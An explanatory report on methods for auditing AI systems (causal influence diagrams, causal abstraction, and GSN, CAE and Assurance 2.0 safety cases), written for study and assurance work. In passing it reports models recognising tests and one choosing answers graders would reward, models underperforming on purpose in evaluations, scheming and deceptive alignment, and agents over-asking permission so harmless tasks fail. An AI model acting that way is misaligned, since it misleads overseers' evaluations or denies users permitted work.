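*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses the example of total cholesterol, the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL) and high-density cholesterol (HDL). LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 140, an HDL of 60 and a 10% risk of heart disease. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every 10 units of LDL add one percentage point to the risk and every 10 units of HDL remove one.

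| How the doctor lowers the total from 200 to 180 | LDL | HDL | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reducing LDL | 120 | 60 | 8% |
| By reducing HDL | 140 | 40 | 12% |

The intervention do(total cholesterol = 180) therefore has no single effect. A doctor cannot use a causal graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease to predict what lowering the total would do, even though the graph looks normal and the two may well be correlated in the data. Spirtes and Scheines show that an analysis that allows for ambiguous interventions can still reach some reliable conclusions, but it has to answer "can't tell" more often.

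"User opinion" may have the same problem. In the recommender example, moderate users click mild posts at a rate of 0.5. Suppose the label "extreme" covers two groups. Some users are angry with the other side and click polarising posts at a rate of 0.7, while others have been won over by careful arguments and click them at a rate of only 0.45. An auditor runs an experiment in which moderate users read persuasive essays until a survey classes them as extreme. These users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.45, so the auditor predicts that the recommender will get more clicks from mild posts and leave its users moderate. But the recommender's own posts make users angry, and angry users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.7, so the recommender shows them polarising posts.

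The auditor can check for this problem by setting the node in several ways and comparing the effects. If the effects differ, the node needs to be split, here into "angry" and "persuaded". This problem affects the path test less than the numbers, because if no version of "opinion" affects the reward, there is no incentive to influence any of them. But an auditor who has measured only one version cannot assume that the others have no effect.

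A node called "model's goal" is even harder to match to the trained system. A developer could try to change the goal through an instruction, more training or changes to the model's internal activations. These methods might have the same effect in the developer's tests but different effects elsewhere. For example, a model given a new goal by an instruction might drop it as soon as somebody gave it another instruction.

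Højmark and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they first tried to change a model's beliefs about one authority at a time. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which EU law requires programmers to use list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions, so the intervention had changed two beliefs instead of the intended one. They solved this by specifying both beliefs and making them conflict, much as a doctor could specify LDL and HDL separately.

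The models were taught these beliefs through training because a model might not believe an odd preference stated in its instructions, or might treat it as a test. Some models did recognise such tests, and one chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

### Finding the decision and the utility by experiment

A diagram's arrows may be wrong even when its nodes are well defined. Different diagrams can fit the same data on a system's normal behavior, so choosing between them requires setting a variable from outside and seeing what else changes.

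Kenton and colleagues extended this approach in *Discovering Agents* to identify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Each variable in their graphs is paired with a mechanism variable that represents the rule determining its value, so an experimenter can change the rule as well as the value.

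A mouse chooses to go left or right, slides across an icy floor to a new position, and may find cheese there. If the experimenter changes the floor so that the mouse always slides the opposite way, the mouse will learn to choose the other direction. It will also change direction if the cheese moves. The mouse's direction is therefore a decision, unlike the direction of a ball rolling across the same floor, which would not adapt to either change.

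This leaves two candidates for the utility, the mouse's position and the cheese, because the mouse responds to changes in the rules for both. The experimenter can test which it is by breaking the link between them, so that the cheese turns up regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how it slides, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese, so the cheese is the utility.

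To test a recommender, an auditor could change how opinions affect clicks in a simulation, retrain the recommender, and see whether it chooses different posts. Retraining is necessary because a program with fixed parameters and no information about the change cannot adapt to it, but retraining a large model is expensive. The result also describes the training process together with the model it produces, not just the model.

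The method also assumes that the experimenter has chosen the right variables. If the experimenter had never recorded the cheese, the mouse's position would have looked like its utility. The experimenter must also be able to intervene on every variable and every rule, and the system must be capable enough to detect that a change has happened. A recommender trained too briefly to learn that opinions affect clicks would appear not to target opinions, but might start to with more training.

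Carey suggests that only a handful of researchers have used incentive concepts in practical experiments partly because doing so requires this kind of knowledge. For example, to train a recommender that does not manipulate its users, developers need to know either how its choices change people's preferences or how those preferences would develop naturally. Data on natural development may be expensive to collect.

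One hope is to get the causal structure from the AI system itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, argue that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it can reach its goals under a wide enough range of changes. Carey replies that real systems cannot cope with every change, so they may not have a complete causal model. What they do know is usually spread across thousands or millions of parameters, so developers cannot easily read it.

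### When any diagram fits the network

Some researchers use the theory of **causal abstraction** to try to read this structure from a network's internal activations. They propose a simple algorithm, drawn as a causal graph, and look for parts of the network that play the roles of the algorithm's variables. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested such proposals with **interchange interventions**, which copy activations from one run of the network into another.

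Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first adds a and b, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of those neurons with the activity they had for 4, 5 and 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add the stored 9 (4 + 5) to the original 3 and output 12. If the neurons instead stored b + c, the network should add the stored 12 (5 + 7) to the original 1 and output 13. **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the percentage of such swaps for which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

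A network rarely stores a variable in a separate group of neurons. Researchers therefore search for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps because they assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, *any* neural network can be mapped perfectly onto *any* algorithm if there is no limit on the map. One of the assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that lead the network to give the required output. The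 researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

In one of their experiments, a language model had to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random parameters, which could not do the task. An auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the diagram described the models' reasoning perfectly.

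One response is to insist on simple maps. A linear map is less able to compute the algorithm itself, but a good fit then counts as evidence only if the network represents its concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, and conclude that causal abstraction needs assumptions about how models encode information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend a larger role for causal abstraction, using it to explain what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They argue that this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On this approach, a diagram of a network's internals should help to predict the network's behaviour in cases the researcher did not use to find the map.

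An auditor should first fit the same type of map to a network with random parameters. If the diagram fits that network equally well, a good fit to the trained network is not evidence for the diagram. The auditor should then test the map on new kinds of input, such as much larger numbers, as well as on more examples of the old kind.

### A language model that draws its own diagram

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* has the model write its diagram down, which avoids the search through a network's activations. Given a task and a list of possible actions, the model builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks the diagram for errors such as cycles and disconnected parts. A program then converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's instructions, which also tell the model to use the diagram to work out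 how to act more safely and helpfully.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested this method on four language models from 2024. In one benchmark, RedCode-Exec, the models received 4,050 requests involving harmful code, such as a program that deletes sensitive files.

| Model | Refused, basic prompt | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, own diagram | Harmful code succeeded, own diagram |
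|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 52.1% |

The diagrams increased refusals for every model, although at least a third of the harmful requests still succeeded. With GPT-4o, refusals of high-risk tasks on a simulated phone rose by 54 percentage points compared with an existing safety prompt. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of more openly harmful requests, refusals rose by 13 points. But with the diagrams, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading the user's text messages, even when the user had told them to find something there.

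These figures measure whether the method makes models more cautious, not whether their diagrams are accurate. The checking function can detect a cycle but not a missing cause. A model might refuse more often only because drawing the diagram prompts it to think about harm. An auditor could test this by giving the model a diagram with some arrows removed or reversed. If the model's decisions didn't change, the arrows were probably not affecting them, and the diagram would be poor evidence of how the model chose.

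### Measuring the strength of an incentive

An auditor with the right diagram may still want to know how strong an incentive is. Carey points out that this is difficult to measure because the definitions compare situations that cannot happen together. For example, the strength of the recommender's incentive to change opinions depends on how often a user would click polarising posts if they held the opinion that mild posts would have given them. No real user can see only polarising posts and also hold the opinion they would have formed by seeing only mild ones.

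To estimate a strength, an auditor therefore has to add assumptions about independence that may not be testable with data. The AI system's own knowledge may not help either, since Richens and Everitt's result covers only what an agent knows about the effects of interventions, not these counterfactuals. Carey suggests looking for alternative definitions that are easier to test.

Carey also recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses. For shutdown, the person giving the instruction needs to know whether the system will stop and whether it has left copies of itself running elsewhere, and a path in a diagram does not establish either.

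## Goal structuring notation and claims-arguments-evidence diagrams

To argue that an AI system will stop when told to, a developer needs a causal graph, test results, and reasons to trust those results. Goal structuring notation (GSN) and claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) are common notations for diagramming such an argument. The rules for reading their arrows specify much less about a diagram's meaning than the rules for causal graphs do.

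### Symbols and links

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments and on methods for breaking engineering requirements into goals. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis (1998) gave a step-by-step method for building the diagrams. Users from industry and universities agreed on the first standard in 2011, and in May 2021 SCSC published a third version, which added symbols for challenging an argument. The notation is well established in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

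GSN has six main elements. The examples are adapted from the standard, and most of them concern a factory press.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the subgoals support the goal | Argument over all identified hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Inspection report |
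| Context | Rounded box | Background information or a definition | The press's design documents |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author does not support | The engineers have identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

Goal structuring notation has two kinds of link. *SupportedBy*, an arrow with a solid head, runs from a claim to whatever supports it. *InContextOf*, an arrow with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows cannot form a loop, so no goal can support itself, but one goal can support several others.

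CAE has claims, evidence, and arguments that explain how the evidence supports the claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses CAE rather than GSN because it is easier for newcomers to read. The template mainly uses two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into particular kinds of attack. *Substitution* replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. For example, "the system is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the system failed a set of tests on finding security flaws". Either step can go wrong, so the argument node has a side-claim, for example that the list of attacks is complete or that the tests resemble real conditions.

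A GSN author might write the same side-claim as an assumption or as another subgoal. A strategy in GSN also contributes less to the logic of an argument than an argument node does in CAE. SCSC advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic of the argument.

### What the GSN standard settles

Under the rules, a context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument below that goal, and nothing in that argument may contradict the context. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. In practice, a word's meaning can still change lower in the argument. SCSC gives the example of "software", which might mean all of a system's software in the top goal but only the application software further down, so nobody has argued that the operating system is safe.

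The arrows under a goal mean that its subgoals are jointly sufficient, but they do not show what happens to the goal if one of them is false. SCSC states that a goal with two strategies requires both lines of argument. But in one of its examples, evidence defeats one of a goal's three subgoals, and the goal remains valid with weaker support. GSN has a symbol for alternatives, a solid diamond with a label such as "1 of 3", but it is meant for reusable patterns. Authors normally have to make the choice and remove the diamond before they deliver the argument. A finished diagram therefore looks the same whether every subgoal is essential or any one of them would be enough.

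An arrow also does not show how strong the support is. Under the rules, an author who links a goal to a test report asserts that the report is sufficient to establish the goal. Yet SCSC also describes these arguments as generally inductive and leaves readers to decide whether they believe the goal. It suggests questions for reviewers, such as whether two apparently separate analyses depend on the same flawed model. An author can also put a small solid square, called an assurance claim point, on a link to refer readers to a separate argument for trusting that link, but the square does not show how convincing that argument is.

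The hollow diamond that marks a goal as undeveloped raises a similar problem, because no rule determines whether the goals above it still count as supported.

A dashed arrow runs from an objection to the element or link it challenges, and a cross marks whatever the objection defeats. In SCSC's main example, a new objection defeats its target immediately, and the target recovers only if somebody defeats the objection. SCSC also allows other procedures, in which an objection only raises a doubt to resolve later. SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In the same example, an objection defeats the reasoning below a goal, but the experts still consider the goal true, although it has no support left.

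Even within the standard, the terms for objections have inconsistent meanings. In the advice to reviewers, *rebutting* a claim means giving evidence for the opposite conclusion, and *undercutting* means attacking the reasoning. For example, if someone argues that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph, pointing out that the road is private undercuts the argument. In the advice on drawing challenges, rebutting means objecting with a supported claim, and undercutting means objecting with a piece of evidence. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and intends to fix it in the next version.

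### A cyber-misuse argument in GSN

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. It would not suit a model that is good at hacking, whose developer would have to argue from its safeguards instead. The upper part of the template looks like this in GSN:

- Goal G1: Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
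  - Context C1: The planned deployment, such as access only through the developer's servers.
  - Strategy S1: Argument over conventional and novel attacks.
    - Assumption A1: Conventional and novel attacks are the only kinds that could make the risk unacceptable.
    - Goal G2 (undeveloped here): The AI system gives attackers no uplift for conventional cyberattacks.
    - Goal G3: The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
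      - Solution Sn1: Evidence of monitoring.
      - Solution Sn2: Protocol for revising the safety case.
      - Solution Sn3: Emergency protocol for taking the system offline.
      - Challenge CG1: Novel attacks could do harm faster than the developer can respond.
      - Challenge CG2: The developer has strong incentives not to shut the system down.

C1 applies to everything below G1, including the emergency protocol. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline, because people can copy it and pass it on. If C1 described an open-source release, Sn3 would contradict it and the diagram would break the rule on context. Software that checked only the links would not detect this contradiction.

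The table lists what the GSN drawing leaves open.

| Part of the diagram | Open question | What the template's text adds |
|---|---|---|
| G2 and G3 | Does G1 fail if only one of them is false? | The threshold for acceptable risk comes from outside the template, so a small uplift might still be acceptable |
| Sn1, Sn2 and Sn3 | Are they alternatives, or does G3 need all three? | It needs all three, since monitoring is useless if nobody acts on what it finds |
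| The links below G3 | How strongly does the evidence support the claim? | The template treats a claim as completely true once evidence supports it, and leaves probabilities to future work |
| The diamond on G2 | Does G1 count as supported in the meantime? | The full template develops one threat in detail and only sketches the others |
| CG1 and CG2 | Is G3 defeated or only in doubt, and what happens to G1? | A complete safety case should include an answer to both challenges |

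Goemans and colleagues' definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap, although they consider assumption A1 logically true because the two are opposites. They define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition.

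In the full template, G2 rests on claims about particular threats. One is that the system cannot help someone with technical skills but little knowledge of cybersecurity find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. A substitution turns this into a claim about scores on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the system must find a hidden string in a target computer. Other claims cover whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and whether the evaluators saw the best the system could do. They might not have if, for example, their prompts were poor or the system underperformed on purpose.

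In this argument, "uplift" means only that the system raises an attacker to the level of a more skilled kind of attacker, here someone with one to three years' professional experience. Suppose the system instead lets an attacker hit a thousand targets in the time it used to take to hit ten, using the same simple methods. This is not uplift in that sense, and the attacks are not novel, so G2 and G3 could both be true while G1 was false. Goemans and colleagues say that future work should cover larger and more frequent attacks. The arrows from G1 mean that the claims below it are sufficient to establish it, but the template has not yet shown this.

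### The missing argument step

Feakins and colleagues criticise claim G3 for missing an argument step. GSN permits a direct link from a claim to evidence, but SCSC lists jumping to evidence too early as a common error. In its example, an author claims that a plant satisfies a "defence in depth" requirement and cites only the plant's design. SCSC recommends adding subgoals that explain how the design satisfies the requirement.

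The rules for challenges would lead an author to the same repair. CG1 does not deny that the developer monitors the system. It denies that monitoring is enough, so it should target the inference from the evidence to G3. When an inference has several links, SCSC requires the author to insert a strategy for the challenge to target. But a strategy can lead only to goals, so the author would also have to write subgoals explaining what each piece of evidence shows. They might be:

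- Monitoring would reveal a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm.
- The developer would then reassess the risk correctly.
- The developer would take the system offline in time if the risk had become unacceptable.

Writing out these subgoals makes it easier to see that G3 is too strong. Monitoring may catch an attack early, but it cannot show that there is no risk of one. The subgoals support the weaker claim that novel attacks would not do unacceptable harm, which is all that G1 needs. CG2 is now an objection to the last subgoal, because a written protocol is poor evidence that the developer would shut the system down, even though it is evidence that the developer can.

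Goemans and colleagues could reply that their text already contains the missing reasoning, which is that developers cannot test for attacks nobody has foreseen and so must watch for them and respond. They also raised both challenges themselves. They present the template as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety, and say it is meant to make explicit an argument developers already rely on when they release a model after testing it. They hoped this would reveal specific points of disagreement, and it has. This is a good defence of the template as a research proposal. But if a developer copied the diagram into a real safety case without the text, an auditor would have to guess why the evidence supports G3.

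Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases neglect development, and their complaint applies to the template too. Goemans and colleagues limited the template to deployment decisions and expect other safety cases to cover training decisions. Feakins and colleagues reject this kind of division because the stages of development affect each other. For instance, what a developer removes from the training data affects which dangerous requests its safeguards have to block later.

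### A GSN case for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues drew their own safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each hazard, they argue over controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and cite published research as evidence.

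They give an example of the risk analysis behind such a diagram. A model learns about CBRN weapons from its training data, and there is too much data to remove this knowledge completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the remaining risk has to decide whether to accept it, and may also have to accept a side effect, since training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic.

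On deception, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remaining risk, but an auditor would have to ask whether the rate measured in tests holds in ordinary use.

This diagram covers development better than the cyber template does, but its top goal is much broader than its support. Under GSN's rules, its arrows mean that controlling the hazards shown is enough to prevent a catastrophic impact. Feakins and colleagues say they chose two of many possible hazards as an illustration. A developer who used the case for a real system would have to add the others or narrow the top goal.

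### Storing the diagrams as data

Programs for drawing safety cases need a common format to exchange them. The Object Management Group, which sets software standards, has defined one, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate GSN into SACM and includes a script that does so.

| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim |
| Undeveloped goal | Claim marked "needsSupport" |
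| Assumption | Claim marked "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim marked "axiomatic" |
| Solution | Reference to an artifact, such as a test report |
| Context | Claim, or reference to an artifact |
| SupportedBy link | Asserted inference or asserted evidence, with the arrow reversed |
| InContextOf link | Asserted context, with the arrow reversed |
| Strategy | Reasoning attached to a link |

Converting GSN to SACM reverses the arrows. A GSN arrow from A to B means "A is supported by B", whereas a SACM arrow runs from the premise to the conclusion. A reader who forgets this when comparing the two formats will think the evidence rests on the claim. A GSN strategy, which is a separate box between a goal and its subgoals, becomes a note on the inference in SACM. This fits SCSC's advice that a strategy should only explain the argument.

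The translation loses some information. The script has no rule for the dashed arrow that marks a challenge, so in the cyber example CG1 would become an ordinary claim with no connection to G3. An auditor who received the file might not realise that CG1 was an objection. The script also has no case for a goal that is both undeveloped and *uninstantiated*, meaning that the author still has to fill in details such as the system's name. The script would drop both marks. Templates for AI safety cases are likely to contain many such goals, because developers have to fill in the details and supply the evidence for each new model.

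The GSN standard does not permit a link from a strategy directly to a solution, but the script can also translate such a link. A program could therefore convert a badly formed diagram without reporting an error. Even after a perfect translation, two programs could give different answers on whether G1 still holds if G2 is lost, because the translation rules do not cover that question.

### Safety arguments in words

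Some people find diagrams harder to follow than text. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, includes himself among them and proposes five ways of writing a GSN argument without the picture. Holloway, who worked at NASA, applied all five to one example, a control system with three hazards. Here they are applied to the cyber argument instead:

| Style | Part of the cyber argument |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it gives no uplift for conventional attacks and poses no risk of novel ones. |
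| Structured prose | *Claim:* the system poses no risk of novel attacks. The *evidence* for this claim is the monitoring, the revision protocol and the emergency protocol. |
| Outline | Claim 1.2: No risk of novel attacks. Evidence 1.2-a: Monitoring. |
| Mathematical proof | Line 3: No unacceptable cyber risk. Reason: lines 1 and 2, given assumption A1. |
| LISP, a programming language that uses nested brackets | (context ServersOnly (claim NoCyberRisk (claim NoUplift) (claim NoNovelRisk (evidence Monitoring)))) |

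Some of these styles make a rule of GSN easier to see. In the LISP version, a context applies to everything inside its brackets, so readers can see where it stops applying. In the proof, each line lists the earlier lines it depends on. If someone refutes line 2, an auditor can quickly find every later line that needs a new reason. Holloway writes "establish" instead of "prove" at the top of the proof, because safety arguments are rarely deductive and the layout might otherwise suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

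Ordinary prose gives the writer the most freedom, and so the most opportunity to hide a gap in the argument. But Holloway does not think prose has to be unclear. Lawyers and philosophers make careful arguments almost entirely in prose, and in an earlier study by Holloway and others, the safety case that was easiest to understand was written in prose.

Holloway expected that safety engineers would eventually write their arguments mainly in text and use diagrams only as an aid. This was an opinion, as Holloway had not tested the five styles on readers and knew of no experiment that had properly compared such notations. Such an experiment would be hard to design, partly because researchers would first have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to leave people unconvinced of a true claim or to convince them of a false one.

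## Logical semantics for safety-case diagrams

A GSN diagram does not show whether its top goal still holds when something below it fails. Several researchers have tried to answer this and similar questions with mathematics. The most limited proposals cover only a diagram's shapes and arrows. Others treat each box as a statement that is true or false, and a few translate the sentences inside the boxes into logic.

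### Rules for shapes and arrows

In 2012 the GSN standard had few rules of syntax and no semantics, according to Denney and Whiteside, in *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (2012). With their colleague Pai, they defined a GSN argument as a mathematical structure that software could check. The fuller version, from Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, has three parts:

- a set of nodes;
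- labels that give each node's type, text, metadata and state of development;
- a relation, →, that records which nodes connect to which.

One of the rules concerns strategies:

if n → m and n is a strategy, then m is a goal, an assumption, a justification or a context.

This puts GSN's ban on arrows from strategies to evidence into a form that a program can apply.

Another rule forbids arrows directly from one goal to another, although GSN allows them. Denney and Pai wanted authors to put a strategy in between, which would force them to explain why the subgoals support the goal. They acknowledge that people often break this rule in practice, and their software, AdvoCATE, accepts both conventions. An auditor told that a diagram is "well formed" therefore needs to know which rules the software applied.

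Once a diagram has this structure, software can help people build and read it. An author can write a *pattern*, a reusable argument with blanks, and specify what may go in each blank and how many times a branch may repeat. The software then fills in the pattern from, for instance, a table of hazards, with one branch per hazard.

An author can also collapse part of a diagram into a single box. This helps with large safety cases, such as one for an unmanned aircraft in which a single slice had more than 500 elements. The rules let a collapsed section appear as evidence only if every path inside it ends in evidence, so an author cannot hide an unfinished goal this way. Denney and Whiteside used such boxes to make a computer-generated proof about an aircraft's aileron software readable, mainly by hiding its trivial conditions. But the author decides which conditions are trivial, so an auditor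 should open some of the boxes.

Metadata allows more specific searches. If authors have labelled each hazard with its likelihood and severity, a reader can search for only the parts of the argument about unlikely but catastrophic hazards. The search will miss any hazard that somebody forgot to label.

More recently, *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translated the binding text of the whole GSN standard, sentence by sentence, into an *ontology*, a machine-readable description of kinds of things and the relations between them. The ontology has 468 assertions and 58 rules. The paper's example is an argument that a large language model resists adversarial attacks. An auditor or engineer could query the argument to find which goals the objection "Jailbreak" affects, which of the lowest goals have no evidence, or which evidence is more than 180 days old.

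Some of OntoGSN's rules go beyond syntax. If an assumption is not true, one rule marks every element that relies on it as not true either. Read literally, this rule is too strong, because an element can lose its support without being false. Suppose the goal "the model gives attackers no uplift" relies on the assumption that the evaluators used good prompts. If their prompts were poor, the tests were weak, but the model may still give no uplift.

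### Treating each box as true or false

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a framework in which safety-case authors still write claims in ordinary language but make every reasoning step deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. This approach is called **natural language deductivism**, a name a critic first used as an insult. Unlike a mathematical proof, it requires only plausible premises, so its conclusion is only plausible too.

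One of their examples is a claim that a testing process is sound. It has three subclaims: the method of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that people will actually use. For an AI evaluation, these might become:

- the grader scores answers correctly;
- the staff ran the test properly;
- the tested model is the one the company will release.

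All three could be true of a test whose questions were in the model's training data, so they do not guarantee that the process is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a side-claim, as in CAE, that the three subclaims cover every way in which the process could go wrong. With W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the subclaims and C for the parent, the step becomes

(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) ⇒ C.

Logically, the side-claim is just one more subclaim. Its purpose is to give reviewers a specific statement to attack. Here they could point to the leaked questions, and the author would have to add a fourth subclaim that the model had not seen the questions before. In a draft, an author who cannot yet say what a step lacks can write "something missing here" as the side-claim. Nothing supports this side-claim, so it marks the step as unfinished.

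Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks.

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "Safe to deploy" becomes "poses no unacceptable cyber risk when people use it through the developer's servers" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about real attacks becomes a claim about test exercises |
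| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods | Cyber risk becomes conventional and novel attacks |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims | A system's failure rate comes from the failure rates of its components |
| Evidence incorporation | Supports a claim directly with evidence | A test report supports a claim about the model's score |

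Evidence normally enters an argument in two steps. The author first uses it to support a claim about something *measured*, such as "the model solved 4 of the 40 exercises", and then uses that claim to support one about something *useful*, such as "the model cannot help a novice attack a power station". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, show why the gap between these claims matters with an example from the Second World War. American analysts counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. The count covered only planes that had survived, so the measured claim was that a plane can survive heavy damage to its fuselage, which does not imply that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes.

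The two steps also help when evidence is out of date. Suppose a company checked its method of judging test results on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The measured claim is still true, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the company can't tell from the check how the method handles the new requirements unless it knows more about how the method works. The same problem could arise when a developer checks an automated grader on one model and uses it on the next.

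### What "valid" means in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby use "valid" and "sound" in their logical senses, but they count each reasoning step as one of the argument's premises. If "S guarantees C" and S are both premises, then C follows. Validity therefore depends only on the diagram's structure. The diagram must be connected, have a single top claim, and end in evidence or assumptions on every branch. CLARISSA/ASCE, the software that accompanies the framework, enforces this structure.

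As a result, the software would accept an argument that a model poses no cyber risk because it writes good poetry, as long as there was evidence about the poetry. The software treats every step as sound unless a person objects, so someone still has to read each step and judge whether its subclaims and side-claim guarantee the parent claim. If a safety case passes this kind of validity check, an auditor can conclude only that every claim in it has an argument or evidence attached.

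Bloomfield and Rushby want people to judge an argument sound only if belief in its top claim is *indefeasible*, which means that the developers have searched for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the developers have knowingly accepted them.

### How an objection reaches the top claim

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can record a doubt by attaching a defeater to any part of the argument. The defeater is itself a claim, which people can support or refute with further arguments. Its status determines the status of the claim it challenges.

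| The defeater is | The challenged claim becomes |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Whatever it would be without the defeater |
| Not yet investigated, or still without enough support | Unsupported |
| Confirmed | Unsupported |

A parent claim is also unsupported unless its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. An unresolved defeater therefore removes support from every claim above it.

In the cyber-misuse argument, one challenge is that the developer has strong incentives not to shut the system down. In GSN, experts decide how this challenge affects the goals above it. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, it leaves unsupported both the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks and the top claim that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk, however good the evidence about conventional attacks is. The developer might refute the challenge with a second defeater, for example by showing that an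 outside body has the power to take the system offline.

The top claim could still be true, because a novel attack might never occur even if the developer is reluctant to shut the system down. Concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it has failed is a formal fallacy called *denying the antecedent*. Bloomfield and Rushby make an exception for *exact* defeaters, which are the negation of the claim they challenge. If an exact defeater is true, the challenged claim is false, but the claims above it are still only unsupported.

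An "unsupported" status can therefore call for different responses. If nobody has investigated the defeater, it needs to be investigated. If it is confirmed, the developers have to change the argument or perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a *residual doubt*. The logical assessment ignores residual doubts, which could make an argument look stronger than it is. Before relying on the status of the top claim, an auditor should read the list of residual doubts and ask who accepted each one.

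### Labels inside the boxes

A program that treats each claim as a single true-or-false unit cannot notice that two claims contradict each other. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, address this by adding labels to each box in an Assurance 2.0 argument. The labels state which *object* has which *property* in which *environment*. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes

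claim([arducopter_software], [fit_for_purpose], [arducopterEnv]).

The authoring software then converts the case into *answer set programming*, a way of writing rules and exceptions from which a computer can draw conclusions. Evidence becomes facts, reasoning steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query for a solver called s(CASP). If the solver cannot derive the top claim, the user can query the opposite claim, and the result shows which unresolved defeaters are responsible.

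Murugesan and colleagues define six properties to check, and illustrate them with a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot.

| Property | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | Whether the top claim follows and no defeater is unresolved | The software is fit for purpose |
| Consistency | Conflicting properties of the same object | "No vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
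| Adequacy | Everything that a claim of this kind requires | The software must meet its intent, be correct and have no unacceptable side effects |
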